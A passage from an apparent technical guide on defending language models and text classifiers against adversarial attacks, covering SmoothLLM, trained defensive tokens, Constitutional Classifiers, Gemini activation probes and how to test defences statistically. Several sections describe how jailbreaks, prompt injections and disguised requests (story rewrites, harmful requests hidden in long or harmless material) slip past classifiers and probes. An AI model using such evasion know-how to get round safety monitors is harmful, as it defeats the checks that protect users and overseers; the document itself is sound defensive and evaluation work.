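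A milder change to the input can also weaken the model's own refusals. When Jain and colleagues randomly split words into smaller tokens, the GCG attack's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 52%, but the success rate of harmful requests with no attack added rose from 6% to 11%. The model had apparently learned to refuse such requests mainly when they were tokenised in the usual way.

### SmoothLLM compares answers to altered copies

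Robey and colleagues' SmoothLLM relies on the fact that GCG strings often stop working after a few characters change. It handles each prompt as follows:

1. Make N copies and randomly change q% of the characters in each.
2. Generate an answer to every copy.
3. Have a judge mark each answer as harmful or harmless.
4. Return an answer that agrees with the majority.

The average attacked prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the added string. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about 9 of them in the string. The request usually remains readable, and voting makes the result less dependent on chance in any one copy, as with the voting defences for classifiers.

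With two copies of the prompt and 10% of characters replaced, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 98.0% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52.0% to 3.1% on Llama 2. With more than six copies, the rate fell below 1% on both models. SmoothLLM protected less well against PAIR, because a persuasive prompt remains persuasive with a few typing errors. It only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. Across four models, it reduced PAIR's success rate by 60%, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter.

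SmoothLLM needs no training and works with any model that accepts text, but if it makes ten copies of a prompt, the model must generate ten full answers. The service cannot show the user anything until it has compared them. Robey and colleagues note that GCG needs about 256,000 queries to make one adversarial string, far more than SmoothLLM uses on one prompt. However, an attacker may be able to reuse a string, while the operator must run the defence on every request. With ten copies, the operator's extra queries exceed 256,000 after about 28,500 requests.

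The changes can also make answers to ordinary questions less accurate. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, altering 5% of characters and using 20 copies lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%.

Robey and colleagues report that a variant avoids this loss on an instruction-following test. It answers the original prompt unless every altered copy produces a harmful answer. As they describe the rule, however, if an attack failed on the copies, the system would answer the original prompt, on which the attack still works. They report that the variant gives similar protection, but an operator should check how their program handles this case before using it.

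### Defensive prompts and trained prefixes

The cheapest add-on is a written instruction, such as a reminder to ignore commands in the attached data. It requires no training and adds only a few tokens to each request. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, compared such instructions with five trained vectors that the operator places before the input. These vectors resemble PlugAT's virtual tokens, but here the frozen model generates text. (LAT-ReFT's results came from classifiers, so they are no guide to this use.)

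To train the vectors, Chen and colleagues took about 51,000 ordinary instructions and added injections to half of them. The desired output was the model's own answer to the original instruction, which helped preserve its usual style. Training then adjusted the vectors t to minimise

−log p(y | t, x)

where x is the input, with or without an injection, and y is the desired answer. For a model with embeddings of length 4,096, this means training only 20,480 numbers. As with CAT, this saves little computation compared with a defence that changes the model's weights. Training took an hour on four A100 graphics processors.

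The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. StruQ fine-tunes the whole model on the same kind of data. "Reminder" is an instruction to ignore commands in the data, and "sandwich" repeats the user's task after the data. The second column shows how often a language-model judge preferred the model's answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo. The other columns show how often the model followed an injected instruction.

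| Defence | Preferred answers (%) | Simple injections (%) | GCG injections (%) | TaskTracker (%) | InjecAgent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1 | 69.2 | 96.2 | 26.6 | 33.0 |
| Reminder | 26.2 | 29.8 | 97.1 | 23.3 | 34.3 |
| Sandwich | 29.7 | 60.6 | 100.0 | 11.1 | 21.4 |
| Five trained vectors | 28.5 | 0.5 | 24.6 | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| StruQ | 28.2 | 0 | 17.3 | 0.18 | 1.8 |

TaskTracker is a set of 31,000 injections, and InjecAgent tests whether a model calls a malicious tool. The trained vectors protected the model almost as well as full fine-tuning, with little change in the quality of ordinary answers. But the gain against GCG varied widely. The attack's average success rate over four models fell from 95.2% to 48.8%, but it was still 73.6% on Qwen2.5-7B.

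The vectors are more than 100 times as large as ordinary word embeddings, which may explain why written instructions cannot match them. Their position matters too. When Chen and colleagues trained five vectors to go at the end of the input instead of the start, the share of preferred answers fell to 5.1%.

A customer who rents the model can use the vectors only if the provider supplies them or accepts embeddings as input. Chen and colleagues also warn that the vectors do not protect against jailbreaks.

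*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) trains a suffix to defend models against jailbreaking. The training used 25 harmful instructions and 500 optimisation steps on one A100 GPU, with Llama-2-7B-chat as the target.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, guards its main model with separate classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer as the model writes it. The main model's weights do not change, and the classifiers need only its inputs and outputs, but Anthropic fine-tunes a language model for each classifier.

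The training data come from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted topics. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of household chemicals and restricts help with obtaining or purifying dangerous ones. The developers prepare the data in four steps:

1. A model without safety training writes requests on the permitted and restricted topics.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
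3. Other programs translate and paraphrase the examples, and add known styles of jailbreak.
4. The developers add harmless text from contractors to reduce false alarms.

After each token, the output classifier scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Early in training, each token's score contributes separately to the loss. Later, the loss depends increasingly on the highest score up to each token, because one high score is enough to end the answer in service.

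### Separate tests of protection and refusals

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, and the strongest evidence of protection comes from the one that refused more often. They first built a prototype from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 took an active part. The participants tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers offered up to $15,000 per report.

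For each question, a language model listed the details that an unguarded model typically gave. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points as the unguarded model's. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attacks, none of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. The prototype would have refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it was not fit for public use.

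The later system used smaller classifiers, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and covered only chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. The test included 5,681 attempts using methods absent from the training data, but people did not spend thousands of hours attacking this system.

With the classifiers in place, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 more refusals) in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. The increase was larger for harmless chemistry questions. The classifiers also increased inference compute by 23.7%.

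### How the 2026 version reduced the cost

In January 2026, Anthropic researchers described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). They found that the older system was vulnerable because each classifier checked only part of the conversation. Some attacks hid a request within harmless material, and others produced answers whose meaning was clear only alongside the prompt. Such disguises can also make the answers worse. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

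The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This increased the classifiers' computation by 50%. To reduce it, they then used a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable from the first classifier because it does not refuse anything by itself.

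If the stronger, second-stage classifier uses 1 unit of computation per exchange, the first-stage classifier uses about 0.33. With about 10% of traffic going to the second stage, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange. In practice, the new system cut computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier, but a factor of 3 came from a newer model and a more efficient program, so the cascade accounted for a factor of about 1.8.

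The final version replaces the first classifier with an activation probe, a small function of the hidden states that the guarded model has already computed:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h contains the hidden states from all layers for one token, w and b are trained, and σ converts the score into a probability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-weight model would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-weight classifier would need about 8 billion.

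The probe has to score an answer before it is finished, but its training label applies to the complete exchange. Training therefore averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one unusual token does not cause a refusal. For example, one score of 8 and fifteen of −2 average about −1.4, which still indicates harmless text.

The loss also gives more weight to positions with higher average scores. If two positions score −3 and 2, their weights are about 0.7% and 99.3%. This lets the probe treat a harmless opening as harmless even when the rest of the answer is harmful.

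When the probe sends an exchange to the second classifier, the system combines their scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The two tend to make different mistakes, so the combination works better than either alone. The probe can run only where the operator can access the hidden states, and a new main model generally needs a new probe.

The researchers ran this system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 to measure what it would do on live traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of traffic. The table compares the four designs, with the older system's computation set at 100. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

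| System | Relative computation for classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals on real traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

The 3.5% is a share of the older classifiers' computation, not of the guarded model's. If the older system added 23.7% to the guarded model's computation, as in 2025, the new one would add about 0.8%. This is a rough estimate, because the two studies used different classifiers and guarded models.

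The probe and cascade cannot explain most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, because Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of only 0.073% for their own version of the older design. The overall rate can also hide refusals that are concentrated among particular users. The probe, for example, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

The evidence of better protection rests on few successful attacks. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in roughly 1,700 hours. Participants in the reward programme had found none for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme later did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

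### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has also deployed probes on its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are difficult to filter because legitimate security work often involves similar questions.

Probes that average scores over the whole prompt failed on long inputs. A simple linear probe missed 99.1% of attacks in long prompts, because a short harmful request hardly affects an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The preferred probe instead calculates weighted averages over groups of 10 tokens and uses the highest one. It missed 3.0% of these attacks, although its training data contained only short prompts. Using the highest score risks more false alarms on longer prompts, because they contain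 more scores that could trigger one. One version that used the highest single-token scores flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

The preferred probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions about security. It missed 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a separate classifier, missed 20.7% of the rewritten attacks but flagged 14.1% of the harmless security questions.

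Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade that uses the probe's verdict when its score is very high or very low and sends the remaining prompts to Gemini. When the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini, its estimated error was lower than the probe's or Gemini's alone. They also report that a cascade can have a lower error than Gemini alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. However, the margins of error are wide, and most overlap. The researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

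### Why the percentages cannot be ranked together

These tests count different events, and they choose the inputs differently.

| Test | What counts as success | What the rate covers |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler on a classifier | the label changes | texts the classifier first got right |
| Jain and colleagues' GCG test | the model answers a harmful request | harmful requests with an added string |
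| Chen and colleagues' tests | the model follows a hidden instruction | inputs that contain an injection |
| Sharma and colleagues' automated test | the answer includes enough harmful detail | prompts that had already worked on a model without safety training |
| Cunningham and colleagues' human test | one method works on more than five of eight questions | all queries from the attackers |

The choice of prompts can greatly change the measured success rate of attacks. In Sharma and colleagues' automated test, attacks succeeded 86% of the time on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers. On a sample of prompts from their human test, the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also without classifiers, was about 14%. The human attackers had often softened their questions to get past the classifiers, so even a model with no safety training gave sufficiently harmful answers only 16% of the time.

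Test results also depend on the judge used to decide whether a reply is a jailbreak. Robey and colleagues found that heavy changes to a prompt sometimes led the model to reply that the question made no sense, and that several common judges classified this reply as a jailbreak. A word-substitution test on a classifier avoids this problem because the tester can compare the output with a known label.

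Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries depends on the attackers' skill and on how many failed attempts they make. It is not the probability that a jailbreak will work, and one universal jailbreak may work repeatedly once someone has found it. The rate therefore cannot be compared with a figure such as PlugAT's 20.8% accuracy under TextFooler.

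## Testing the defended system

Published figures can't tell an operator how well a defence will protect a particular service, because they depend on the attacker's limits, the test texts and the training run. The operator has to test the defended service itself. This procedure works for any of the modules described so far:

1. Fix the threat. Write down what the attacker may alter, which outputs they see and how many queries they may send.
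2. Attack the undefended model within those limits to get a baseline.
3. Attack the complete pipeline within the same limits. Generate new altered texts instead of replaying those that fooled the undefended model.
4. Include attacks that played no part in training the module, and at least one that exploits knowledge of how it works.
5. Repeat the test with several random seeds. A seed determines the random choices a program makes in training or in service.
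6. Measure clean accuracy and latency (response time) on the same build, meaning the same weights, settings and number of random copies that faced the attacks.
7. Ask people to label a sample of the texts on which the attacks succeeded.

### Limiting the attacker

Li and colleagues tested eleven defences under the same attack limits in their 2021 benchmark and released the software as TextDefender. They capped altered words, synonyms and queries, as described in the first section, and required a sentence encoder similarity score of at least 0.84 between the original and altered texts. They allowed up to 50 synonyms per word because a longer list hardly lowered BERT's accuracy any further.

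The query cap of 50 times the text's length lets an attacker try every synonym of every word once, but it leaves few queries for the repeats needed to average out random noise. A fair test of a randomised defence therefore needs a higher cap.

Limits on which words an attack can substitute can change the results more than a defence does. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) attacked an undefended BERT on AG's News, then repeated three of the attacks under a stricter rule that each substitute's embedding have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word's. TextFooler already follows this rule.

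| Attack | Success rate, original limits (%) | Success rate, stricter rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 64.95 | 16.38 |
| BERT-Attack | 79.43 | 20.72 |
| BAE | 14.27 | 0.32 |

The tester also has to decide whether the defence may use the attacker's list of synonyms. Li and colleagues first built separate lists for attack and defence from different word embeddings, then let the defences use the attacker's list. Accuracy under TextFooler on AG's News rose from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER and from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE. An operator cannot choose which list an attacker uses, so the lower figures are the better guide to performance in service.

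### Attacking the complete pipeline

The attack program should treat the whole service as one classifier. If a rewriter T processes texts before they reach the model f, the program should search for texts that make f(T(x′)) wrong. If the service includes a detector that rejects texts, an attack succeeds only when the label is wrong and the detector lets the text through. If an attack makes the model mislabel 60 texts and the detector flags 45 of them, the attack has succeeded on 15, although a search that also tries to avoid the detector may succeed on more.

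Replayed examples make a defence look better than it is because many of them only just fool the undefended model, as in the test of GPT-4o as a rewriter.

A defence can also work much better against the attack used to train it than against others. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on film reviews, some of them altered by DeepWordBug. Accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 37.4%, but accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 17.8% to 22.4%. Testing with DeepWordBug alone would have shown almost four times as much improvement as testing with TextFooler alone.

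The common attack libraries are also old. Wang and Lin (2025) note in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* that TextAttack contains only methods from before 2021 and that OpenAttack stops at 2020. Developers have had years to design defences against these attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

### Checking whether altered texts keep their meaning

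A substitution that changes a text's meaning may also change its correct label. The model's new answer may then be right, but an automatic test still counts it as an error.

Human judges have reached very different verdicts on adversarial texts, partly because researchers asked them different questions. Jin and colleagues asked judges whether each TextFooler text was similar to its original, scoring "similar" as 1, "ambiguous" as 0.5 and "dissimilar" as 0. The average score was 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for a textual entailment task. For 100 substitutions from each attack, Hauser and colleagues instead showed judges a short fragment with the altered word highlighted and asked how far they agreed that the change preserved the fragment's meaning.

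| Attack | Substitutions rated above "somewhat agree" (%) |
|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24 |
| PWWS | 13 |
| BERT-Attack | 7 |
| BAE | 3 |

BAE did worst even though it had the strictest limit on sentence similarity, so an automatic similarity score is a poor substitute for human judgment. Hauser and colleagues suspect that judges who compare two long texts overlook small changes, which would explain the higher scores in earlier studies.

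They then estimated how often a whole altered text keeps its meaning. If a share v of substitutions is acceptable and substitutions are independent, a text with i substitutions is acceptable with probability vⁱ. For TextFooler, this gives 24% for one substitution, 5.8% for two and 1.4% for three. After accounting for how many words each attack changed, they concluded that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks did not preserve meaning.

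The independence assumption could bias this estimate in either direction. Hauser and colleagues think it makes the attacks look better than they are, because readers become less tolerant as changes accumulate. But if some texts contain many easily replaced words, acceptable substitutions will cluster there, and more texts will keep their meaning than the formula predicts. The standard is also strict, because one doubtful substitution disqualifies a text even when its label is still correct.

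Other studies found a higher share of valid examples. The attack in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) chose substitutes with the same sememes, or basic units of meaning, and human evaluators judged 78% to 79% of the altered SST-2 texts valid. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), judges labelled the sentiment of sentences before and after a synonym substitution. The label stayed the same for 85% of original sentences and 71% of sentences that the researchers had already altered to make them vulnerable.

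For a classifier, it is most useful to check whether the original label is still correct after the text has been altered. The tester can mix altered and original texts, ask people to label them without saying which is which, and remove from the error count the cases where they agree with the model's new label. If attacks change the model's label on 60% of texts but readers agree with the new label in a quarter of those cases, the model is wrong on 45%.

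### Why small leads need error bars

A test uses a sample of texts, and another sample would give a slightly different result. For an accuracy p measured on n independent texts, the standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Zheng and colleagues tested PlugAT, the module of trained prefix vectors, on the 872 sentences in the SST-2 development set. Under TextFooler, BERT with PlugAT got 20.8% right and BERT trained with InfoBERT got 18.3%, a difference of 21 sentences. The standard errors are 1.37 and 1.31 points. If we treat the two samples as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.37² + 1.31²) = 1.90 points.

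PlugAT's lead of 2.5 points over InfoBERT is only about 1.3 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.2 to 6.2 points, so the data are compatible with InfoBERT being slightly better. PlugAT's gain over the undefended model, which scored 4.9%, is much more certain, at 15.9 points or about ten standard errors.

The next table gives the sampling error for an accuracy of about 20%. The last column gives the size of a two-standard-error gap between two such systems, again assuming the samples are independent.

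| Test texts | Standard error (points) | Gap equal to two standard errors (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 11.3 |
| 872 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 1,821 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

A paired test would be better because both systems faced the same original sentences. It ignores the sentences on which both systems succeeded or both failed. If b is the number that only PlugAT got right and c the number that only InfoBERT got right, McNemar's test uses

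(b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

The difference b − c is 21 in both of the following cases, but its statistical significance depends on how often the systems disagree. With b = 41 and c = 20, the lead is 2.7 standard errors and unlikely to be chance. With b = 111 and c = 90, it is only 1.5 standard errors. Zheng and colleagues report totals rather than results for each sentence, so readers cannot run this test on their data, but operators can run it if they save the result for every text.

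These error bars leave out the variation between training runs. Two modules trained with the same settings but different seeds can differ in robustness on the same texts. Zheng and colleagues don't report this variation, but Raina and colleagues report a spread with each result, apparently from repeated runs. It was 0.5 points for the ordinary DeBERTa under TextFooler but 2.2 points for one adversarially trained version, almost as large as PlugAT's lead over InfoBERT.

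Repeating the training takes less compute for a small module than for a whole model, and every run can use the same frozen classifier. The operator should report all the runs, because reporting only the best result under attack overstates the protection. If the operator wants to deploy the best run, testing it on new texts gives a fairer estimate of its accuracy.

### Why scores from different papers disagree

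Three papers report tests of BERT on SST-2 under TextFooler with the TextAttack library's default settings. The table gives the accuracy under attack and the size of each test.

| | Zheng and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Wang and Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (%) | 4.9 | 6.32 | 6.59 |
| PGD (%) | 16.5 | 12.63 | 8.73 |
| InfoBERT (%) | 18.3 | 8.29 | not tested |
| Test sentences | 872 | 1,821 | 1,821 |

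InfoBERT scores higher than PGD in one paper and lower in another. Its own score differs by 10 points between the two, about seven standard errors, so the choice of test sentences is unlikely to explain the whole difference. PlugAT's 20.8% and the 30.37% for PURE, which removes the dominant direction from the hidden states, come from these separate experiments, so they are not directly comparable.

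The experiments differed in several ways:

- **Test split.** Zheng and colleagues used the development set because the organisers of GLUE, the language-understanding benchmark, keep the test labels private. Wang and colleagues used a version of SST-2 with a labelled test set.
- **Training data.** Wang and colleagues trained on 6,920 sentences. The training set in the GLUE version has about 67,000 examples, so Zheng and colleagues may have used almost ten times as many.
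- **Training time.** Zheng and colleagues allowed up to 10 epochs (passes through the training data), while Wang and colleagues used four.

These differences cannot explain the two lower PGD scores. Wang and Lin used the same split as Wang and colleagues and also trained for four epochs, but their PGD score was 3.9 points lower. That gap is almost four standard errors, even when the comparison is not paired by sentence. The learning rate, batch size or seed may account for it, but the published details are not enough to tell.

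A method's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. Li and colleagues varied ε, the largest perturbation PGD could use in training, and tested each model on AG's News. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 21.8% with ε at 0.01 to 43.6% at 0.1 and 45.2% at 1. Removing the limit also gave 45.2%, because PGD took too few steps for the perturbation to reach a size of 1.

In one study, removing FreeLB's limit on perturbation size and taking 30 search steps raised its accuracy under TextFooler on AG's News from 31.6% to 51.5%, the best result in the study's main comparison. A new defence can therefore seem better than adversarial training because its developers compared it with a poorly tuned version. An operator choosing between two defences should test both on the same data split and put similar effort into tuning each.

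### Distorted confidence scores

Attacks such as TextFooler look for word substitutions that lower the model's confidence in the correct label. If the confidence barely moves, the search fails even when there is one that would cause an error. A model can therefore seem robust because its scores are uninformative.

Raina and colleagues demonstrated this without changing any of a model's labels. They divided the logits by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

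pᵢ = exp(lᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(lⱼ/T)

Suppose the logits for "hostile" and "favourable" are 4 and 1, and a substitution lowers the first to 3. At T = 1, confidence in "hostile" falls from 0.953 to 0.881, and the attacker can see that the substitution helped. At T = 0.1, both confidences round to 1.00000. Lowering the temperature doesn't change which logit is larger, so the predicted labels and clean accuracy stay the same.

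Some training methods cause such overconfidence by accident. DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training first developed for images, rescales gradients during training. Raina and colleagues traced its overconfidence to this rescaling and found that adding it to PGD had a similar effect. The table shows DeBERTa's accuracy on film reviews under TextFooler.

| Model | Attack uses the original scores (%) | Attack uses corrected scores (%) |
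|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.82 | not given |
| The same, with confidence raised | 54.35 | 17.82 |
| DDi-AT | 56.54 | 18.36 |
| PGD with rescaled gradients | 58.02 | 17.73 |

Correcting the scores removed almost all of the apparent gain. The check works as follows:

1. Collect the defended system's logits on clean texts with known labels.
2. Find the temperature that minimises the average of −log p for the correct label.
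3. Run the attack on a copy of the system that uses this temperature.
4. Submit the resulting texts to the original system and count its errors.

Raina and colleagues recommend this as a minimum for every robustness test, but it can miss extremely underconfident models. For one model whose confidence was always close to 50%, the correction left accuracy under TextFooler at about 22%. When they then searched for the temperature at which attacks did the most damage, accuracy fell to 17.82%, the same as for the ordinary model. This search takes longer because the tester has to repeat the attack at each temperature.

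Transferring altered texts from an ordinary model is a less reliable check. It lowered DDi-AT's accuracy, but by less than correcting the temperature did.

Voting can also hide scores that would help an attacker. If the system reports the share of 100 random copies that received each label, many substitutions leave the top label's share at or near 100%. Li and colleagues compared voting with averaging the copies' logits. On AG's News under TextFooler, SAFER scored 78.6% with voting and 31.8% with averaging. They recommend averaging when testing whether a defence works.

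The higher figure still applies to a service that returns only votes and faces only TextFooler. But an attacker may use a method designed to work from labels alone, so the tester should include one. A tester with access to the logits should also report the result with averaging.

### Separating protection from random luck

Randomness can make a defence look stronger or weaker than it is. It can make a defence look too strong by disrupting the attacker's search, as with AdvFooler. To check for this, the tester should let the attack average the model's outputs over several queries for each candidate text, and raise the query cap to allow for the extra queries. If accuracy then falls sharply, the protection depends on limiting how often the attacker can query the service.

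A randomised defence can also look weaker than it is if the test stops at the first wrong label. Suppose the system classifies each altered text correctly 60% of the time. If the attacker tries five such texts and the random draws are independent, the chance of at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The test then counts the attack as successful, although the text that produced the wrong label will usually fail if the attacker submits it again.

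Classifying each final text 20 times with new random draws shows how often the text fools the defended system. The tester should report this rate and the first result, because they describe different risks. An attacker who needs a spam message to get through once can keep resubmitting it, while one who wants the same text to work on many accounts needs a high success rate per submission.

Removing the randomness is another useful check, but it may change the classifier in other ways. The exact version of PURE gave almost no protection on MRPC, but its accuracy on clean text was also lower, at 75.77% compared with 82.20% for the randomised version. To isolate the effect of randomness, a tester should keep the trained weights fixed and average the outputs over many draws.

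### Measuring clean accuracy and latency on the same build

A defence's settings usually affect protection, clean accuracy and speed together. Hauser and colleagues tested a defence that makes eight copies of each text, replaces some words in each with similar ones, and adds up the classifier's logits. With an ordinarily fine-tuned BERT on AG's News, it cut TextFooler's success rate from 84.99% to 10.32%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.57% to 87.89%. (The defence drew its replacements from the same embeddings as the attack, which probably helped it.)

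Protection, speed and clean accuracy should all be measured with the same settings. If the protection figure comes from running the model on eight copies of each text, the speed and clean accuracy figures should too, rather than coming from a single pass. Latency tests should use the service's own hardware and its usual mix of short and long texts. The operator should record the slowest 5% of responses as well as the average, since a few long documents can take much longer than the rest.

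Detecting a small loss of clean accuracy requires a large sample. In the earlier example of a rewriter that changed 20 labels in 1,000 and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, the paired standard error is √20 ÷ 1,000, or 0.45 points, so the loss could easily be due to chance. If the same proportions held in 10,000 texts, the standard error would be 0.14 points and the loss would be fairly clear. A sample this large is practical because each clean text goes through the system once, whereas attacking a text can take hundreds of queries.

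## Choosing a defence and running it in service

Testing every kind of module could take months, so an operator has to narrow the choice first. The level of access to the model rules out the most options. The expected attack, the latency limit, the available data and the consequences of a false alarm narrow the choice further.

### Starting from access

In the table, "API only" means the operator sends text to another company's model and gets back a label or an answer. False alarms include any correct result that the defence spoils. Each row ends with the kind of defence to test first.

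| Access | Expected attack | Latency limit | Data available | Cost of a false alarm | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API only | misspellings | tight | ordinary text | moderate | spelling corrector |
| API only | synonym substitution | about 100 milliseconds | attacks on a similar model that the operator owns | moderate | trained rewriter, such as ATINTER |
| API only | synonym substitution in long texts with many clues to the label | loose | none | moderate | voting on fragments |
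| API only, text-generating model | jailbreaks | must keep pace with the answer | a written policy and generated examples | high | classifier that reads the prompt and answer together |
| Output scores | synonym substitution | tens of milliseconds | recent clean traffic | low, because staff or a rewriter handle flagged texts | two-query detector, such as RTD-Guard |
| Hidden states | synonym substitution in long texts | tens of milliseconds | clean training texts | low, for the same reason | density detector |
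| Hidden states, text-generating model | harmful requests | very tight | labelled prompts | high | probe, with a stronger classifier for doubtful cases |
| Full gradients, weights must stay fixed | changes throughout the text | tight | the task's training set | high | prefix vectors, such as PlugAT |
| Full gradients, weights must stay fixed | strings added at the end | very tight | the task's training set | high | hidden-state edits, such as LAT-ReFT |
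| Full gradients, fine-tuning already due | any, if each success does serious harm | no extra time | the training set and ample computing power | high | adversarial training |

An operator can also use defences from rows that require less access. For example, a team that owns six classifiers for the same task may prefer one rewriter to six sets of prefix vectors.

Adversarial training has a better general record than detection. NIST (2025), the US standards institute's report on adversarial machine learning, lists three kinds of defence that have remained effective against stronger attacks: adversarial training, randomised smoothing (the family of voting methods that includes SAFER) and formal verification, which proves mathematically that no permitted change alters the output. It also cites a study that bypassed ten detection methods. Much of this evidence comes from image models, and all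 three defences reduce accuracy somewhat or require more computation.

NIST deliberately does not prescribe how an organisation should choose a defence, but it recommends comparing defences on all their measures at once. An operator can drop a module that does worse than another on protection, accuracy on clean text and latency. If one module protects better and the other makes fewer errors on clean text, the operator has to decide how serious each kind of error is.

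### When a module repays its clean loss

Suppose a module lowers clean accuracy by c points and raises accuracy under attack by g points, and a share p of the traffic is adversarial. The module adds errors on clean texts in proportion to (1 − p)c and removes errors on adversarial texts in proportion to pg. If all errors cost the same, the two balance when

p = c ÷ (c + g)

Above this share, the module reduces the total number of errors. The table applies the formula to published results under TextFooler.

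| Module and dataset | Clean loss (points) | Gain under attack (points) | Break-even share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATINTER, AG's News | 0.2 | 54.8 | 0.4 |
| PlugAT, IMDB | 0.3 | 23.9 | 1.2 |
| ATINTER, SST-2 | 0.4 | 19.2 | 2.0 |
| PURE, SST-2 | 1.21 | 24.05 | 4.8 |

The ATINTER gains are calculated from 100 minus the attack success rate. Converting them to accuracy over all texts raises the SST-2 gain slightly, to 2.2%. The PURE row compares two ways of fine-tuning, so it applies only to an operator who already planned to fine-tune.

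If a missed attack is w times as harmful as an ordinary error, the formula becomes p = c ÷ (c + wg). When w is 10, PURE's break-even share falls from 4.8% to 0.5%.

These break-even shares are uncertain when the clean loss is small. ATINTER's loss of 0.4 points on SST-2 is about four sentences out of 872. If the true loss were 1.4 points, the break-even share would be 6.8% instead of 2.0%.

The gain is uncertain too, because real attackers may not use anything like TextFooler. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that passed 4,600 uncertain cases to analysts. Among these cases, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples (2.2%), made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images. Their share of all traffic is unknown, and any page that fooled the detector completely never reached the analysts. An operator should therefore measure g on alterations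 found in their own traffic as well as on standard attacks.

When choosing thresholds for Google's Gemini probes, for example, Kramár and colleagues gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the missed-attack rate. These weights apply to rates, so one false alarm doesn't necessarily count for more than one missed attack. If 1% of prompts were attacks, there would be 99 harmless prompts for each attack, and one missed attack would count as much as about ten false alarms. The researchers gave the false-alarm rate on harmless security questions only a twenty-fifth of the weight of the rate on ordinary prompts, because they were willing to accept some false alarms there.

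### A moderation service with a million messages a day

Suppose a company has validated a classifier that labels English messages as abusive or acceptable. It wants to keep the weights fixed, so it considers a rewriter such as ATINTER. The ATINTER researchers expect their method to work for toxicity and hate speech, but *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* tested it on only four datasets, none of them about abuse, so they urge operators to evaluate it thoroughly on those tasks first.

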